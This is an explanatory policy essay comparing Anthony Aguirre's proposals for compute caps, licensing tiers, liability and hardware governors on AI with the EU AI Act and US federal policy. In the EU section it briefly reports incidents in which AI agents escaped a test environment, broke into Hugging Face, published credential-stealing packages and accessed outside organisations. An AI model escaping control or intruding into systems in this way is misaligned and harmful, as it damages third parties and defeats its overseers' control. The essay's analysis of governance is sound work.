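# Anthony Aguirre's "Keep the Future Human" compared with the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and US federal policy

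## What the essay asks lawmakers to do

*Keep the Future Human*, a March 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, argues that governments should stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, at least until people know how to keep such systems under control. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. By AGI he means AI that combines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability.

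The argument goes back to *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, where Aguirre (2024) reasoned that nobody knows how to make a very capable system care about what people want, and that solving this problem would create others. A perfectly obedient system would give its owner so much power that rival governments would want to seize or destroy it. Competition between owners would also push each to hand more and more decisions to the machine. Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of such systems, because "Tool AI", his name for systems that stay under human control, could deliver most of the medicine, science and productivity that people hope for. He notes that the essay is not an official position of his institute, though he considers it compatible with the institute's positions.

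### Why he regulates computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a cluster of chips or a running model works. In 2024 Aguirre estimated that a system like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to handle text at human speed.

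Governments already use this unit. The EU AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the 2023 US executive order and California's SB 53 both set one at 10^26. Aguirre favors compute because regulators can count and audit it, and because the hardware is scarce. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. He grants that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

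In *Chapter 8*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments must prevent a runaway to superintelligence, with limits as crisp as possible. He wants them to manage powerful general-purpose AI instead, because it already exists and comes with many gray areas. He doubts that a compute limit would stop AGI unless it were quite low, so his compute caps are mainly meant to block superintelligence, and he relies on liability and licensing to address AGI.

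### The four measures

"Keep the Future Human" first asks lawmakers to make developers calculate and report the compute behind every model that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation. Good-faith quarterly estimates would be enough at the start, but later each output would have to carry a cryptographically attested compute total. About a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver 10^18 FLOP/s, and at full speed they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months.

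The essay then asks lawmakers to cap the total compute behind any model output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of operation at 10^20 FLOP/s. Nobody could lawfully exceed either cap, though governments could adjust both.

The third measure is strict, joint and several liability for anyone who builds or runs a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under strict liability, developers and operators must pay for harm even without proof that they were careless, as the law already requires of people who transport explosives or keep wild animals. Joint and several liability lets a victim recover full damages from any one responsible party, which must then recover shares from the others. Aguirre wants both because fault is hard to trace in a system that many companies helped to build and none of them fully understands. He also doubts that a fine at the end of a long lawsuit would deter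 a very large company, so executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Legislation would also specify when a judge may order a company to stop training or running a system.

A developer could get back to ordinary fault-based liability through a safe harbor. Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* list the ways in:

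- training and running the system below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps;
- building a system that is "weak" (roughly, below human experts at its intended tasks), "narrow" (a fixed and limited set of tasks) or "passive" (hardly able to act without a person directly involved);
- guaranteeing that the system is safe, secure and controllable.

Most of these require a safety case (a documented argument that the risk stays below a stated level) and approval from an agency or an accredited auditor. The compute safe harbor requires only credible estimates of training compute and top running speed.

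Aguirre sees liability as a stopgap that legislators could enact quickly, because developers are already liable for damage they cause. In the long run, he wants a regulator, probably a new agency, to issue licenses by tier.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
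| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent safety audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | National authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus a non-removable kill switch, controllability, cybersecurity, alignment with human values and robustness to misuse |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibited | Prohibited |

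Aguirre puts GPT-4 in RT-1 because he considers it general but neither autonomous nor expert-level. He classes DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as expert but narrow, and cites OpenAI's o3 as a language model with strong intelligence. His proposal does not exempt models with freely downloadable weights, and it would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

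At RT-3 the state could refuse permission before training begins, but it is less clear how much the developer must prove at that point. The main text calls for quantitative safety guarantees "before development" at the top end, while the tier table requires only an approved plan before training and leaves the guarantee until deployment. A legislator would have to choose between them. The choice matters a good deal because Aguirre argues that it is dangerous to build a system first and judge its safety afterwards, since a company that has paid for a system is under enormous pressure to use it.

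### Three compute lines and one counting rule

The measures together produce three thresholds for training compute, each with a matching one for speed.

| Training compute | Running speed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^18 FLOP/s | The developer must report |
| At most 10^26 FLOP | At most 10^19 FLOP/s | Highest level at which lawmakers could set the compute safe harbor |
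| Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibited |

A model between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP falls under strict liability only if it is strong in all three properties, and even then its developer can try to qualify for one of the other safe harbors.

The appendixes to "Keep the Future Human" set out how to count the computation used to produce a model. The developer starts from the model's output and traces back every computation that could have changed it, including training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If another AI model generated some of the data, that model's training counts too. The tracing continues back until it reaches a point where a human significantly changed the input. Trial models that people looked at and threw away do not count. Aguirre notes that the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are less precise and leave more out.

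The rule bites hardest on distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher took 9.9×10^26 FLOP, just under the cap, and a company then spends 2×10^25 FLOP training a student on its answers. The student's total is

9.9×10^26 + 0.2×10^26 = 10.1×10^26 = 1.01×10^27 FLOP,

and the student is illegal. Counted alone, it would have sat just above the reporting line.

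This closes an obvious way around the cap, since a small model can inherit much of what a large one learned. But the teacher in the example, though lawful, leaves only 10^25 FLOP of room for any model derived from it, so a sensible lab would stop its largest run well short of the limit. The rule also works only if the student's developer knows the teacher's total. Labs usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A company that trained on a rival's outputs could not calculate its model's total unless regulators shared the figures they had collected.

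### From a US request to an international agency

Appendix B sketches one way to get there in four steps. First, the US executive branch would cite national security and ask companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there to pause any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. In a 2024 revision of the earlier text, Aguirre conceded that such a request might lack a clear enforcement mechanism, but he expected most companies to comply. The US government would also press other countries to adopt the same pause and warn them that it might lift its own if they refused.

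Within about a year, an executive order or an existing agency would require registration of every run above 10^25 FLOP and impose obligations on chipmakers. Any tightly connected cluster able to reach 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, using a technique similar to the lock on a stolen phone. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key and signs messages with it, and the governor licenses a limited amount of computing at a time. If the governor withholds the next license, the model stops. Signed messages can also show where a chip is. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. Aguirre also proposes building lists of approved connections into the hardware to keep clusters below a given size.

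After that, the United States, China and the other countries that host advanced chip manufacturing would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Export controls would keep high-end chips from countries that don't join. In the last step, the hardware would report directly to the new agency, and the limits the members agreed on would become legally binding in each country. The agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if it judged that safe.

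Aguirre says that the relevant chips already contain what a first version needs, although a robust one would require later generations of hardware. He largely accepts the political objection, writing that within a single country the scheme looks "a lot like a nationalization of computation", and he expects resistance over privacy and surveillance. He answers that the governor would have access only to the amount of computing, not to data or models, and that nationalizing the strongest AI systems would be far worse.

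### Do the numbers still work?

Both caps rose between 2024 and 2025. A draft dated February 2024 used placeholders, N for the training cap and M for the speed cap, and set the registration threshold at a hundredth of N. A later revision set N at 10^26 FLOP and M at 10^16 FLOP/s. The March 2025 essay raised the training cap tenfold, to 10^27 FLOP, and the speed cap ten-thousandfold, to 10^20 FLOP/s, but kept the registration threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

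The increase in allowed speed is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's earlier reasoning. He estimates that 10^20 FLOP/s would let a GPT-4-like system process text ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster than a person. In 2024, he had warned that humans cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs dramatically faster than they do. The comparison is rough because the 2025 rule applies to the whole cluster behind a model, which may be answering many users at once. Still, a cap this high does little to keep a single system near human speed.

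Aguirre points out in a note that the training cap was higher than the compute used for any model trained by March 2025. The cap was fifty times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. He allowed that the right number might turn out to be larger or smaller.

Since then, capability has grown faster than training compute would suggest. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The pseudonymous forum writer backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure covers both initial training and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been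 too high, which is a reason for caution about any outside estimate of the largest runs.

"Most" leaves room for bigger models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3×10^26 FLOP and that the training run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5×10^27. Nesov had just halved an estimate for an earlier Claude model because of Kaplan's disclosure, so these guesses could also be well off. But if the second guess is roughly right, Aguirre's cap would forbid that run.

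The safe harbor has a more serious problem. If lawmakers set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the highest Aguirre allows, Anthropic could claim it for most of the 2026 Claude models with little more than an estimate of compute, no matter how autonomous and capable the models were, as long as they also ran slowly enough. But Aguirre's counting rule may give higher totals than a company's own, because larger models may have supplied some of the training data, as Nesov suspects happened with Claude Opus 4.8. Lawmakers could also choose a lower threshold, such as 10^25, because "at least ten times lower" sets only a maximum.

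That would buy time, though perhaps not much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs roughly a sixth of the compute to get the same result a year later. If that rate held steady, what took 10^27 FLOP in March 2025 took about 4×10^25 by December 2026. A cap meant to keep capability constant would have had to fall by a factor of more than twenty in those 21 months. Aguirre used a lower figure, a 2.5-fold yearly gain in image recognition, but still wrote that a compute limit would not stay useful for very long if the most capable systems improved at that rate.

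Verification suffers in the same way. A cluster just under 10^18 FLOP/s does not need the governor's permission described in Appendix B. At full speed, it would take more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP in March 2025 takes about 4×10^24 now, and the same cluster could train it in roughly fifty days. backslashN concluded that Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that the new methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, so matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP, well beyond a small hidden cluster. Kaplan also still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

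Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the same evidence as a reason to change the rules. IT之家 reports that he thinks compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expected and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own can miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers, the same figure as Aguirre's reporting threshold. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

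Aguirre anticipated much of this. He wrote that better algorithms might make a lower cap necessary, or might make the amount of compute largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need more detailed rules based on risk or capability. His plan already includes some rules of this kind. The tiers up to RT-3 depend on what a system can do, and so does strict liability, apart from the one safe harbor. But the RT-4 prohibition, the only part of the plan meant to rule out superintelligence altogether, depends only on the two compute figures.

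## The EU AI Act

EU lawmakers first designed the AI Act for systems with a specific purpose, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications. They added a chapter on general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. That chapter is the part of the Act that overlaps most with Aguirre's proposals, and its main compute threshold is the same 10^25 FLOP that he chose for reporting. The Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce the chapter until 2 August 2026. The Commission enforces it through its AI Office.

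### What happens above 10^25 FLOP

The chapter covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had suggested 10^22. Providers of all such models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

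The Act imposes heavier duties on providers of systemic-risk models. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The notice is not a license application, and the provider can train the model without waiting for approval.

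A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This is a little like Aguirre's safe harbor for "weak" systems, where the developer also has to make the argument.

If the classification stands, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion. At 10^25 FLOP, the Act requires more than Aguirre's essay, which proposes only a report at that threshold and bases its safety requirements on what the model can do.

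The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but so far it appears not to have done so. It is not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Aguirre would lower his cap as algorithms improve, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission could reasonably raise the threshold as the frontier advances. If better algorithms bring frontier models below the threshold, the Commission can also designate those models individually.

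### How the Commission counts compute

The Act counts the computation that developers use to improve a model before deployment. Recital 111 in its preamble names pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. The chapter has no threshold for running speed, whereas Aguirre proposes limits in FLOP/s.

Both rules include synthetic data, but Aguirre's rule goes a step further back and includes the training of the model that wrote it. Suppose a company spends 6×10^24 FLOP training a model on text from a rival's model, and generating that text took another 2×10^24. If only those two amounts count, as the recital's wording suggests, the total is 8×10^24 FLOP and the Act's presumption does not apply. If the rival's model took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, Aguirre's total is

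5×10^26 + 0.08×10^26 = 5.08×10^26 FLOP,

which is more than sixty times higher and too much for his compute safe harbor.

The gap is smaller when a company shrinks its own model. Technology's Legal Edge reports that, under the guidelines, a smaller or more efficient variant of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose. If the Commission applied the same reasoning to the 10^25 FLOP threshold, a company could not avoid the systemic-risk duties by releasing only a smaller version.

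The guidelines treat later changes by other companies more leniently. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If a model was trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, another company could use 5×10^24 to fine-tune it, a sixth of the original, without taking on a provider's duties. Aguirre would add the two figures, so the modified model, at 3.5×10^25 FLOP, would need its own compute report. The Commission's approach spares small companies these duties when they adapt existing models, but a fairly modest amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more autonomous or remove its safeguards.

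### Which incidents must companies report?

The duty to report incidents has already caused problems because the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and not for the models inside them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to the Institute for Law & AI, "property" seems to mean physical objects, in which case many cyberattacks would fall outside the definition. The Commission added serious cybersecurity breaches in its guidelines to address this, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

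In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. It did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Act required OpenAI to report the May incident. The Institute for Law & AI is less sure and thinks that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report it.

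### The enforcement powers and their use so far

Since August the Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists them by article of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk; restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it |
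| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a provider that gives false or incomplete answers or refuses access to a model. Before it issues an order under Article 93, it normally holds a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission may make them binding.

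The unit responsible for evaluating models has a small staff for the job. It had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other bodies can help. By September, for example, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* recounts that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on the Article 55 duties for providers of systemic-risk models. More than 30 providers received a request. In September a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers this new because the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection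 with specific incidents.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the summer's best-known incidents, after AI systems had carried out several cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model yet.

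Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at Aguirre's institute, called the requests a necessary first step that would not be enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the law, thinks the AI Office has adequate powers but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them.

### Reach over US companies and armies

In a note to the essay, Aguirre credits the Act with reducing some risks and making even US companies more transparent. One of his two criticisms is that its reach is limited, because enforcement against US companies is weak and military AI is exempt.

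He wrote this in March 2025, almost a year and a half before the Commission could enforce the chapter, and the point about US companies is weaker now. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The fines also depend on worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million.

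Still, the Commission's strongest orders concern the European market. The Commission can stop a US company from selling a model in the EU, but the company can keep running it in California. A company that believed it was close to superintelligence might also decide that giving up its European customers was worth the expense. And nobody yet knows how a US company, or the US government, would react to a recall.

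Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exemption applies however capable the system is, and whether a government or a private company does the work. A developer that sells the same model to banks and to an army still has duties on the civilian side. The exemption is a serious gap for Aguirre, because he wants his compute caps to cover any model and thinks governments see AGI as a potential military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons.

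### Does the Act stop anyone from building AGI?

Aguirre also criticizes the Act for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. He argues that it therefore at most restricts their deployment in the EU and does not stop anyone from developing them.

The Act's list of bans supports Aguirre's claim, since none of them prohibits a level of capability or autonomy. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, which began to apply in December 2026, covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Aguirre arguably overstates how much the Act restricts deployment, since a company may offer an AGI in the EU as long as it meets its duties and the Commission doesn't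 intervene.

The Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models as an example of systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes. A provider therefore has to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of its model. Aguirre doubts that anyone can do this for a superintelligence, so he wants to prohibit it.

How early the duties begin is in dispute. The Commission told Soares that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run, which would cover much of its development. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, described the Act to Soares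 as product legislation and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, some legal authors reconcile the two readings by saying that a developer must comply from the start if it intends to sell the model in the EU, but the Commission cannot enforce anything until the model launches. This view does not cover models that a company never plans to release, such as the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI said was "not intended for public release". The institute argues that the incident still fell under the Act because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part.

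An attack by the internal model alone would have been a harder case. That is close to the scenario Aguirre worries about most, in which a company uses a powerful system inside its own labs to build the next one. Even on the Commission's broad reading, the Act does not let the Commission refuse permission for a training run. "Keep the Future Human" would require such permission for AGI and ban all runs above 10^27 FLOP.

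### Classes by use, tiers by capability

For most AI systems, the Act has four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The level depends mainly on what people use the system for. CV-sorting software is high-risk, even if it is quite simple, because a mistake can keep someone from getting a job. In Aguirre's scheme, the same software would probably be weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence, and so would need no approval. A capable, fairly independent research assistant could reach one of Aguirre's top two tiers, but its capability alone would not make it high-risk under the Act.

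These differences arise because the two schemes are meant to prevent different harms. The Act's classes are meant to protect people from unfair or unsafe decisions, which simple software can already make. Aguirre's tiers deal with systems that people may be unable to control, and he says little about harms such as a biased hiring tool. A government could adopt both schemes without much conflict. Aguirre also gives some weight to how a system is used, and suggests in a note that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

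The chapter on general-purpose models comes closer to Aguirre's approach. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the training compute, the model's level of autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and its results on capability tests. The last three are roughly Aguirre's three properties. The consequences differ, because even a model that scored very high on all three would face the same four Article 55 duties as any other systemic-risk model.

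The general-purpose chapter is also further along than the high-risk rules. The EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### Who pays for the damage

The fines under the Act do not compensate victims. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law for that, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have based liability on fault, whereas Aguirre wants strict liability for AGI.

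The revised Product Liability Directive does drop the requirement of fault. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective AI product can claim compensation from the manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, as Aguirre proposes.

But the victim must still show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts may presume a defect when a company withholds evidence, or when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and a defect is likely. This helps victims in AI cases, but the company can try to rebut the presumption. Aguirre's rule would not require proof of a defect, because he would classify building and running AGI as an abnormally dangerous activity,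 like transporting explosives. A company that transports explosives is liable for a blast even if nothing was wrong with the truck or the packaging.

The directive also protects only individuals, and only against death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all. Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of the July attack, because it is a company. Aguirre's rule covers "any harms" that the model or its actions cause.

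Manufacturers also have defenses. A company can avoid liability if it never put the product on the market, which could protect a lab whose internal model escaped during a test. Gori raised a similar problem. A manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough or whether to examine what the company did to prevent the escape. Another defense applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can limit it. Aguirre wants strict liability partly because nobody fully understands how these systems work, but under this defense a company could use that same ignorance to avoid liability.

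## US executive orders and the federal bills of 2026

The United States has no counterpart to the EU AI Act. Its federal policy on advanced AI has come mostly from executive orders, which are presidential instructions to federal agencies that the next president can cancel. One of these orders, which lasted less than fifteen months, included a reporting rule similar to Aguirre's.

### What companies had to report under the 2023 order

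President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2 instructed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could threaten security or public health. Three thresholds applied until the Secretary defined new ones.

| What the company had | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
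| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its learned numbers), and how they protected the weights and the training process. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Until the government published guidance on testing, these results included any tests a company had run on whether its model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

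The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Another part of Section 4.2, which relied on emergency economic powers, required the Secretary to propose rules that would make US cloud companies report foreign customers who used their machines to train very large models.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. A 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

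### Was it a slightly weaker version of Aguirre's rule?

Aguirre describes the order this way in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, and he is right about the main threshold. His own proposed threshold is ten times lower, so a company that trained a model with 5×10^25 FLOP would have to register it under his rule but did not have to report it under Biden's order.

The order was stronger in other ways. Aguirre's registration rule is mostly about compute, while the order also required test results and security measures. The order's threshold for biological models was a hundred times lower than Aguirre's.

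The larger difference is over permission. A company that had filed its reports could go ahead with a training run of any size, and nothing in Section 4.2 let the Secretary stop it. Aguirre's registration rule doesn't require permission either, but he combines it with a cap, licenses for AGI and a remote governor for every cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s. For clusters, the order required only a report, and its threshold was a hundred times higher.

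The order and the essay both use the figure of 10^20 operations per second, but for different purposes. The order required owners to report any data center capable of that speed, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. In the essay, 10^20 is the highest speed at which anyone may run a model. The owner of a cluster three times that size would have had to report it under the order, but could then have used it freely. Aguirre's rules would let the owner keep the cluster with the governor's permission, but not use all of it to run one model.

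If the order were still in force, its main threshold would now seem outdated. Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 Claude models unless the Secretary had lowered the threshold. Aguirre's threshold of 10^25 would probably cover more of them.

The revocation is also a problem for Aguirre's timetable. If a president introduced registration and the first hardware rules by executive order, as he suggests, a new president could cancel them as quickly as Trump canceled Biden's order. The scheme depends on later generations of chips, so it would need a statute to last until they arrive.

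### From attacking state laws to testing models

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to target state AI laws, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. California's SB 53 is an obvious target. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to win in court. The threat does not seem to have deterred state legislators, since Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found them introducing more AI bills than ever.

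The administration's tone changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. Now some of them publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The FDA must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them, so the comparison suggested something like the licensing Aguirre proposes.

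The draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May had dropped that idea and ruled out mandatory licensing, but he still disliked it. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order has no compute threshold.

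Developers can then choose to ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help select the trusted partners who will get it early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public might have to wait longer. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

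A benchmark avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that a company can stay below it by training more efficiently. But this benchmark measures only cyber skills, so the NSA would have no reason under the order to designate a model that was highly autonomous and very good at AI research unless it was also good at hacking. In practice, these abilities may well arrive together. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders also can't check whether it is set sensibly, as they can with the public compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

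Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Policy Press reads this as forbidding an FDA for AI. That reading seems a little strong, since the clause only keeps officials from treating this section as authority for such a requirement. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could sign a different order.

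The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order is voluntary in form but sets up substantial administrative processes. If Congress ever wanted licensing, the government would already have a set of tests and some experience running them before release.

The order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That does little about a case like the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The order also does not create a way for victims to claim compensation.

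### The accord of 29 September

After a summer of such incidents, the administration turned to the companies themselves. At the White House, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

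1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
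4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord's name is confusing for a reader of Aguirre, who uses "superintelligence" to mean systems far stronger than today's frontier models. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord covers today's models.

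The accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility that lawmakers might one day codify the measures. Trump, however, told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

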